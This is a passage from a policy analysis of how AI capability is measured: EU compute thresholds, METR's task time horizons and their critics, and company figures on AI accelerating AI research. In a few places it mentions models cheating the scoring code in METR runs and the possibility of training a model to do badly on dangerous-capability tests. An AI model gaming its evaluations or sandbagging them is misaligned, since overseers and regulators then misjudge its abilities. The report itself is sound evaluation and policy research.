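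They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been $4.6 \times 10^{25}$. This would keep the list short without repeated decisions, but a company's duties would then depend on what its competitors had trained, which would make them hard to plan for. The Commission would also need reliable figures for the largest runs, which companies are least willing to publish.

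The deeper disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. The threshold should rise with the frontier if officials want to examine the newest and most powerful models, but fall if they want to cover every model above some dangerous level of ability, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. Erben and colleagues recommend the first purpose, partly because improving algorithms make a fixed level of ability hard to track by compute, though they list the choice among the questions policymakers have to answer. The Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models, also fits a rising threshold better. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid doesn't lose that ability when a stronger model comes out. The best argument for no longer covering it is that defenders have had time to adapt, which won't be true for some dangers.

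Governments have mostly argued for a higher threshold on grounds of cost. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

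As of early December 2026, the European Commission doesn't seem to have changed the AI Act's compute threshold from $10^{25}$, and there is no public sign of a delegated act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July, left the duties for the largest models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. *The EU AI Act Newsletter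 #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states advise the Commission, and mentions no change to the threshold.

### Compute as a proxy for ability

Measuring training compute matters only if it helps predict what a model can do. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, more training compute was clearly associated with better text prediction. The link with performance on practical tests is weaker. Compute helps predict average results over many tasks but does not reliably predict results on any one task. This is a problem for safety regulators, who usually worry about particular tasks, such as finding software flaws or planning the synthesis of a toxin.

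The best-known problem with compute thresholds is that training algorithms become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP one year later without exceeding the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues reply that developers have so far used efficiency gains to train larger models instead of reducing compute. This keeps the threshold useful for tracking the leading companies, but much less so for companies a year or two behind, which can match earlier frontier models without appearing on any regulator's list.

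Distillation widens this gap because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one can acquire much of its skill for a fraction of the compute. Whether the small model crosses a legal threshold then depends on how much of the large model's compute counts towards its total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

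Pre-training used to take nearly all of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it according to the results, has changed that. DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on stages after pre-training. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to running the model to produce attempts, which the formula of six operations per parameter and token does not cover. Companies can still calculate their compute from hardware records, but outsiders lose one of their two methods, and officials have to decide which of the runs count.

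The legal count excludes inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A company can get better answers from the same model by letting it run ten times longer on a problem, without changing its training compute.

GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch's researchers estimated that it probably took less training compute because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 would have fallen below the $10^{26}$ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommend, even though it was one of the most capable models in the world when it came out. The GPT-4.5 estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above $10^{26}$, and GPT-5 may have passed the threshold too. Nobody outside OpenAI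 can settle the question, which is a weakness in a legal measure.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses. Erben and colleagues list the same ones but still call training compute the best proxy available before deployment, because the alternatives serve regulators less well at that stage. A company can estimate training compute while planning a model, but it can't run a capability test until the model exists. Others can check the compute used from hardware records without seeing the model or its data. Training compute also tracks cost, so the rules apply to companies that can afford to comply.

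They also argue that compute is hard to fake. A company could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test at little expense. To stay under a compute threshold honestly, it has to use less compute, which makes the model weaker if its methods stay the same. This argument holds better for large differences in compute than for small ones. The factor of two between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is evidently a poor guide to which is stronger, but a developer that uses a thousandth as much compute as the leaders is unlikely to match them, whatever its methods. So compute works reasonably well for deciding which models officials should examine, but poorly for ranking those models. The Act's second route helps catch models that the compute threshold misses, provided the Commission uses it.

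Compute figures are hard to fake only if someone checks them. According to Erben and colleagues, officials could catch false declarations by comparing the two calculations or by asking cloud companies, which hold data on how much their customers compute. To find undeclared training runs, they suggest a register of large computing clusters, rules that make cloud companies identify their biggest customers, and protection for whistleblowers. They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though such a model may come from an efficient developer. In November 2026, according to Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify compute claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without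 new legal powers or international agreements.

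## Task time horizons: how METR builds its series

Training compute can show officials which models to examine, but finding out what those models can do requires testing. METR's time horizon converts test results into hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since changed the tasks but kept the main steps.

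### From tasks to passes and failures

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take a person seconds. In a typical one, the model has to pick the shell script out of four file names. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so the series could not have gone back to 2019 without these short tasks.

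The longer tasks look more like real work. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster. Each task is self-contained, and code scores the result.

METR then timed skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, on the tasks in the same software environment the AI agents used. It used over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.3. For 21 tasks without a usable successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time.

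METR ran each model about eight times on each task, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. It now uses six runs. Where a task has a graded score, METR set a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, that is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. A model that gets most of the way to the pass mark receives no credit, so the method ignores partial progress on the hardest tasks. METR's reviewers now also look for runs in which a model cheated the scoring code, and correct the result.

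### Reading off the horizon

For each model, METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch does for the ECI, but with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's passes and failures. Each task from a large family of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles, counts for less.

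The formula is easier to use after rewriting it in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is therefore the $t$ at which $(12/t)^{0.6} = 4$, which gives

$$t_{80} = \frac{12}{4^{1/0.6}} \approx \frac{12}{10.1} \approx 1.2\ \text{hours}.$$

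The same 12-hour model would look quite different with a steeper curve:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, $\beta = 0.6$ | Chance of success, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

### Why the two figures lie so far apart

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 1. The gap later widened. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies that $\beta$ had fallen to about 0.6.

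The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wide because tasks that take people the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate reaches 80% only at lengths short enough that few impossible tasks remain. If length determined difficulty, a model would pass nearly everything below its horizon and fail nearly everything above it, and the gap would be small. With a $\beta$ of 5, for example, the 80% horizon of the 12-hour model would be about 9 hours.

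This also changes what a 50% success rate means for safety. If every attempt were like a fair coin toss, an attacker could keep trying and would succeed at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen checked how often repeated runs by one AI on one task all ended the same way. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent draws at the rate the fitted curve predicts. Repeated attempts therefore help much less than they would with coin tosses, but an attacker whose task is one the model can do can rely on it far more than "50%" implies.

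Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, explained another weakness of the 80% figure in a January 2026 note for METR. The curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower ends can't move separately. Suppose an old model has a horizon of six hours with a $\beta$ of 0.8, and a new one does about equally well on one-hour tasks but passes 34% of 30-hour tasks instead of 22%. A curve with a horizon of ten hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 fits the new model. The 80% horizon then falls from 64 minutes to 60 because the new model is better at long tasks. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one. The 80% series is therefore a poor choice for a legal trigger, even though requiring 80% reliability sounds more cautious.

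### What a horizon is not

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would try several versions. A long task in METR's sense is something like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes the next problem. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could have shared the work.

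Companies also can't hand a model all work shorter than its horizon. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. If broken tasks alone made a model fail 2% of the time, its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

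Horizons also apply only to the kind of work tested, so a regulator worried about biological weapons learns little from a software horizon. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

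The curve also doesn't show how an agent fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's records of individual runs, argues that time-horizon curves cannot show whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent works through a task. Repeated runs on the same task can show this, but only under assumptions that the data do not verify. Officials need that kind of study to judge how long people can safely leave an agent unsupervised.

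### From seven months to 3.6

The last step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{release date}$$

If the date is in years, $b$ is the number of doublings per year and $1/b$ is the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months. The doubling time for the 80% horizons was 213 days, as expected if they stay about five times shorter than the 50% horizons, because a constant factor shifts the line down without changing its slope.

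The paper already contained signs of faster growth. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months on the longer tasks, but there were too few of them for the researchers to clearly separate the change from noise.

The latest estimate, from Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a pace of tenfold growth a year. Some of the difference from the 2025 result comes from the choice of years. In January, METR (2026) fitted a single line to all the data since GPT-2 and still got a doubling time of 196 days, because that line averages the slow early years with the faster recent ones. The new update also uses different tasks.

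The slope of the trend matters far more for forecasts than any one model's horizon. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues asked when a model would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short. Reaching one month would take 4.8 years from o1's release at the 218-day doubling time they used, but 2.4 years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be only one doubling time later. In his note, Kwa calls the long-run slope and the resulting forecast the paper's most important results. He also writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

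### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace most office workers. He starts from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Code scores every answer, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve resources, and can usually recover from a mistake.

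Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this by rating each of the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Witkin points out that no model's success rate passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. METR replies that models improved at a similar pace on both halves, so the trend holds even if the estimated time horizons are too high.

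This reply is reasonable but covers only part of the range. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Much professional work therefore falls outside METR's data. Results from companies that test agents on their own work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, while the curve for a 12-hour horizon in the example above predicts about 60% at six hours.

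METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Witkin's suspicion that success on tasks a computer can check does not carry over to other work.

Witkin also criticizes how METR measured the human working times that define the unit. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates that there were only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. He also objects that hourly pay rewarded slowness, though the scheme he describes included bonuses for success and for being the fastest. On a task that people finish in four hours on average, at $100 an hour, someone who finished first in three hours would earn $900 including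 bonuses, and someone who took six hours would earn $800. But anyone who had given up on being the fastest would still earn more by going slowly.

METR acknowledges that such choices matter, and Kwa thinks different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter. The choice of whose times to measure can matter much more. On five repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

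Such errors largely cancel out when estimating the growth rate. If METR's testers were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The errors do change the date at which models reach a fixed threshold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model series measured in the maintainers' hours would reach a given horizon 8 to 15 months later than one measured in the contractors' hours. A law that sets a threshold in hours therefore also has to specify whose working speed those hours reflect.

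Errors that grow with the length of the task are worse. Kwa defends the series by pointing out that METR's tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to one, or 13 doublings, so if METR had put the long tasks at twice their true length, only one doubling in 13 would be false. But going from a one-hour horizon to a 12-hour one takes only 3.6 doublings, so one false doubling would be more than a quarter of the apparent progress. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem, because METR had timed people on so few of the long tasks that it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This weakness is more serious for regulators than the narrow recruitment, because they want to know about recent acceleration.

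### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the best models' horizons went from about one hour to more than four. Shashwat Goel pointed out that the original suite contained only 14 tasks in that range. Passing one or two more tasks could therefore lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Goel also noted that the tasks' subjects were public, so a company could train on similar problems and raise its models' scores, perhaps without meaning to.

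Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, and the model failed every attempt at them, which pulled the curve down. Goel suspected that it did badly on these because most were hacking contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training it for.

Kwa largely agreed. In his note, he described the shortage of tasks longer than two hours as a growing problem, and METR enlarged the suite a week later. He also warned readers not to care whether a model is just behind the frontier or 10% or 20% ahead of it.

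Goel also suspected that the S-shaped curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend. This part of his critique is weaker because, as Fithian and Nguyen stress, METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, so nothing in the formula forces later models to follow an exponential trend. The exact shape of the curve also seems to matter little for the 50% figure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

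### Human time as a gauge of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this on METR's enlarged suite, Fithian and Nguyen replaced $\log t$ in the formula with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They used the same curve for all AIs and fitted its shape to the results. The curve was close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

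Horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are almost two doublings apart on METR's chart, but models with those horizons differ much less in their success rates than models two doublings apart elsewhere. The flexible curve also predicted results better than the old one on tasks that Fithian and Nguyen had held back from the fit, by all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves almost coincide.

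The finding has little effect on the overall trend, and Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly reproduced METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks, even if the hours it shows are somewhat inaccurate.

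Human time predicts AI success less reliably outside software. METR found only a weak link between the two when it tried the method on video understanding, and Fithian and Nguyen cite a study of economically relevant tasks with a similar result. Kwa mentions a set of freelance software jobs in which price, which should roughly reflect the hours, did not predict whether a model could do the job, and he doesn't know why.

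The conversion curve is also unknown for tasks much longer than 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the data. If the curve is flat there, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement, and if it is steep, horizons could stall while models keep getting better. Fithian and Nguyen recommend publishing a plot of human time against estimated difficulty beside the horizons. This plot matters more now that METR has begun adding much longer tasks.

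## Companies' own measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

METR's chart shows how fast successive models have improved, but not why. Regulators would particularly like to know whether AI is speeding up the development of new models. If it is, a doubling time estimated from past models is too long, and officials have less time to prepare than the chart suggests. The evidence on this is thin. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that what outsiders know depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

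Outsiders can't fill the gap with their own tests because the logs of what agents did, the experiments they ran, the code that staff accepted and the unreleased models are all inside the company. Including unreleased models can change the estimate. According to Infobae, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the company's progress at 1.7 times its earlier pace, while METR got 1.9, largely because it could include newer, unreleased models. Anthropic also argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

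### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. It was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so the index can change when the rater changes, even if the work doesn't. For example, if one version of Claude rated 20% of a set of projects as led by AI and its successor rated 26% of the same set that way, the index would rise by six percentage points when Anthropic switched raters.

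The share is also hard to interpret, even when the ratings are right. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does. If people complete 100 projects and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude leads 26% of the total, but the original 100 are finished no sooner. If Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100, the index would still be 26%, but people would save about a quarter of their time.

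OpenAI publishes how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, its research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent activity each) for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The November report gives 5.7, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) explains that this figure is per researcher per calendar day. For someone who works five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so usage grew by considerably more than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7.

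The median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A price cut would lower this figure even if nobody changed how they worked. Heavy use also doesn't show that research is moving faster, since agents can spend a long time on work that leads nowhere. OpenAI cautioned in September that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

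Companies also ask their staff. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. A researcher who becomes 12 times as fast at half of her work and no faster at the rest needs

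$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{12} \approx 0.54$$

of the time she needed before, which makes her about 1.8 times as fast overall. If respondents had mainly the first half in mind, a poll result of 12 and a company-wide doubling could both be right.

There is some reason to distrust the answers. In a follow-up to its experiments with programmers, METR (2026) warns again that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Anthropic also handled an earlier survey carelessly. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that the summary had counted a missing response as a negative one, and it asked for a bigger sample and finer answer options.

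Companies can count code more easily than they can measure productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and that the code is no more verbose, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

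### Success rates on real assignments

OpenAI's success rates are more informative because they come from jobs that its researchers actually gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate doubled to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on jobs that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

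Because of this unevenness, the average success rate depends on which jobs researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one kind of job and 25% of another, and never improve. If the easier kind grows from 10% to 30% of all jobs, the average rises from 30% to 41%. OpenAI gives the averages and some of the rates by type, and warned that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. The average could also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder jobs as they come to trust the agents. Publishing the success rate for a fixed mix of jobs would show whether changes in delegation are inflating or hiding improvement.

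An official also can't continue OpenAI's September series with the November numbers. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* notes that OpenAI updated its methodology and extended the series between the two reports. The September data ran from January to July, and the headline finding was that a person still had to step in on more than half of jobs lasting four to eight hours. The November headline is instead the rate at which agents finish alone. The increase from 13% to 35% comes entirely from the November report, so it is safe to quote as a change, but September's figures can't be used to check it.

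Google published the same kind of chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period. Naam's figure of nine minutes for Google comes from that chart. There is no trend to report until Google publishes the chart again with the same method.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Officials who want to know whether research as a whole has sped up have to look at its output. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep an internal version of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR used Anthropic's version when it examined the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

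Its staff, according to the account Zvi quotes, saw benchmark results for unreleased models, records of training compute and how efficiently Anthropic used it, headcount, counts of code, spending on agents, internal surveys, and documents on research Claude had done alone. They also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best met with them frequently and did some of the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

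METR got its figure of 1.9 by plotting the index scores of Anthropic's models over time and comparing the slopes before and after October 2025. It judged the company's overall pace on well-specified tasks to be "around twice" the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Not everyone on its team agreed. Comparing slopes assumes that a point on the index means the same at the top of the scale as lower down, and Lewis's objection to the ECI applies to Anthropic's version too.

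METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, with great uncertainty. According to Rodriguez's summary of the public part of the reasoning, progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers credited AI with large gains in their own areas. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Timing and testimony are weak grounds for a figure as specific as 80%, though the part of the reasoning that Anthropic removed may contain better evidence.

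The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration to Claude Mythos's much larger training run, since larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for this, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR's, since inputs include more than training compute, but it does weigh against the 80% figure.

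Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when analysts compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR redid the calculation with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and almost every version still gave roughly a doubling. These checks rule out the choice of method as the cause of the doubling, but the results would look the same if Anthropic had been catching up.

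METR's report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic made its redactions. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on removed material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, includes METR's admission that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers of the full version might therefore also have disagreed about what it showed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

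### Two years of progress in one

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put its speed-up below the factor of two that its safety policy sets as a threshold. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR, which also saw a private version of the risk report, concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

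One difficulty is that "twice as fast" needs a point of comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which puts the pace at about 1.7 times the old one. But Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025. If it was making them 1.2 times as fast then, the speed-up compared with no AI at all is now

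$$1.7 \times 1.2 \approx 2.0.$$

Nobody has published a measurement of that earlier factor, and a small change in it is enough to move the company across its own limit.

In the end Anthropic used its own judgement to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company said it had in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do.

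### Minutes in the office, hours in the test

Naam argues that the charts overstate both how much AI can do and how fast it improves. Using the link between ECI points and METR's horizon, he predicts that the latest models should achieve 80% success on tasks of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. These predictions are 33 and 41 times as long as the 16 and nine minutes he finds in the companies' own data. The 16 minutes for OpenAI is already generous, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

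Part of the gap depends on whose hours each side counts. Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. The gap also looks larger in hours than in success rates. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, a task 33 times as long as the 80% horizon still has a success rate of 33%. Naam's finding therefore means that agents complete about a third of the jobs on which the extrapolation predicts 80% success, which is a serious shortfall but sounds much less dramatic than "minutes instead of hours".

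The claim of slow growth depends heavily on the 80% mark. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of jobs, gives these rough values:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which is the weakness of the 80% figure that Kwa described. The 80% values are extrapolated far below the shortest jobs in the calculation, so they are very uncertain, and they are close to Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck. Still, growth at the 50% mark is fairly close to the pace of METR's own chart.

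An Anthropic study of Claude Code, which Ftrain quotes, raises another objection to comparing tests with practice: METR measures what a model can do in an idealised setting, while in real use people interrupt the model and it stops to ask questions. This is a good objection to comparing METR's horizons with how long agents run, but it answers Naam only in part, because OpenAI's figures also refer to human working time.

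A result in METR's *Notes* supports Naam. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Naam seems right that officials shouldn't treat a test horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an agent. His evidence that real-world progress is slow is weaker, because researchers choose which jobs to delegate and may now be choosing more ambitious ones.

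### Making the companies' figures comparable

OpenAI's and Anthropic's output figures don't show which company is accelerating more, because they use different baselines. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate for the period since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is therefore 1.2 times that of the industry's frontier, whereas Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 compares the company with its own slower past.

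It would help most if companies agreed on what counts as one task, whose working hours measure its length, whether a task still counts as a success if a person stepped in, and which period is the baseline. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep pace. Accountants can check the spending share, though the companies would first have to agree on how to price their use of their own models.

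When an AI does the rating, the company should use the same version with the same instructions for each measurement, though a model from 2026 may be a poor judge of research in 2028. When the rater has to change, the old and new versions should both rate the same sample of past work, and people should check some of the ratings. Anthropic could do this for its index without revealing anything about the research.

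An outside auditor could confirm that companies follow the definitions, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access is possible. It also shows that an audit is limited when the company being audited can remove the evidence. McCandlish's worry about helping rivals is a reason to keep details from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Zvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report.

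OpenAI argues for mandatory reporting in both of its 2026 reports on research acceleration, so that the public can discuss the risks and the safeguards. It insists that publishing such figures does not mean it intends to let AI improve itself without people. Mandatory reporting would also bind competitors that now disclose less, which is presumably part of its appeal to OpenAI. But if the law required only "indicators", Anthropic could comply by reporting the share of work that Claude leads and OpenAI by reporting its agents' success rates, and officials would have no way to convert one into the other.

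## When models outgrow the test or learn its answers

Common definitions would make the companies' figures comparable, but they can't stop models from outgrowing a test. Anthropic's best task-based tests had already saturated by August, because its models solved so many of the tasks that the results no longer separated a strong model from a stronger one. When a model's training data contains test tasks or their answers, which is called contamination, scores keep rising but nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from memorization.

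### Why a saturated horizon has no upper bound

Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary test because scores bunch up just below the maximum, as they did on MMLU. It is harder to see in METR's time horizon, which has no maximum. A model's failures on long tasks limit its estimated horizon, so when it fails almost none of them, a much longer horizon fits the results almost as well as a shorter one.

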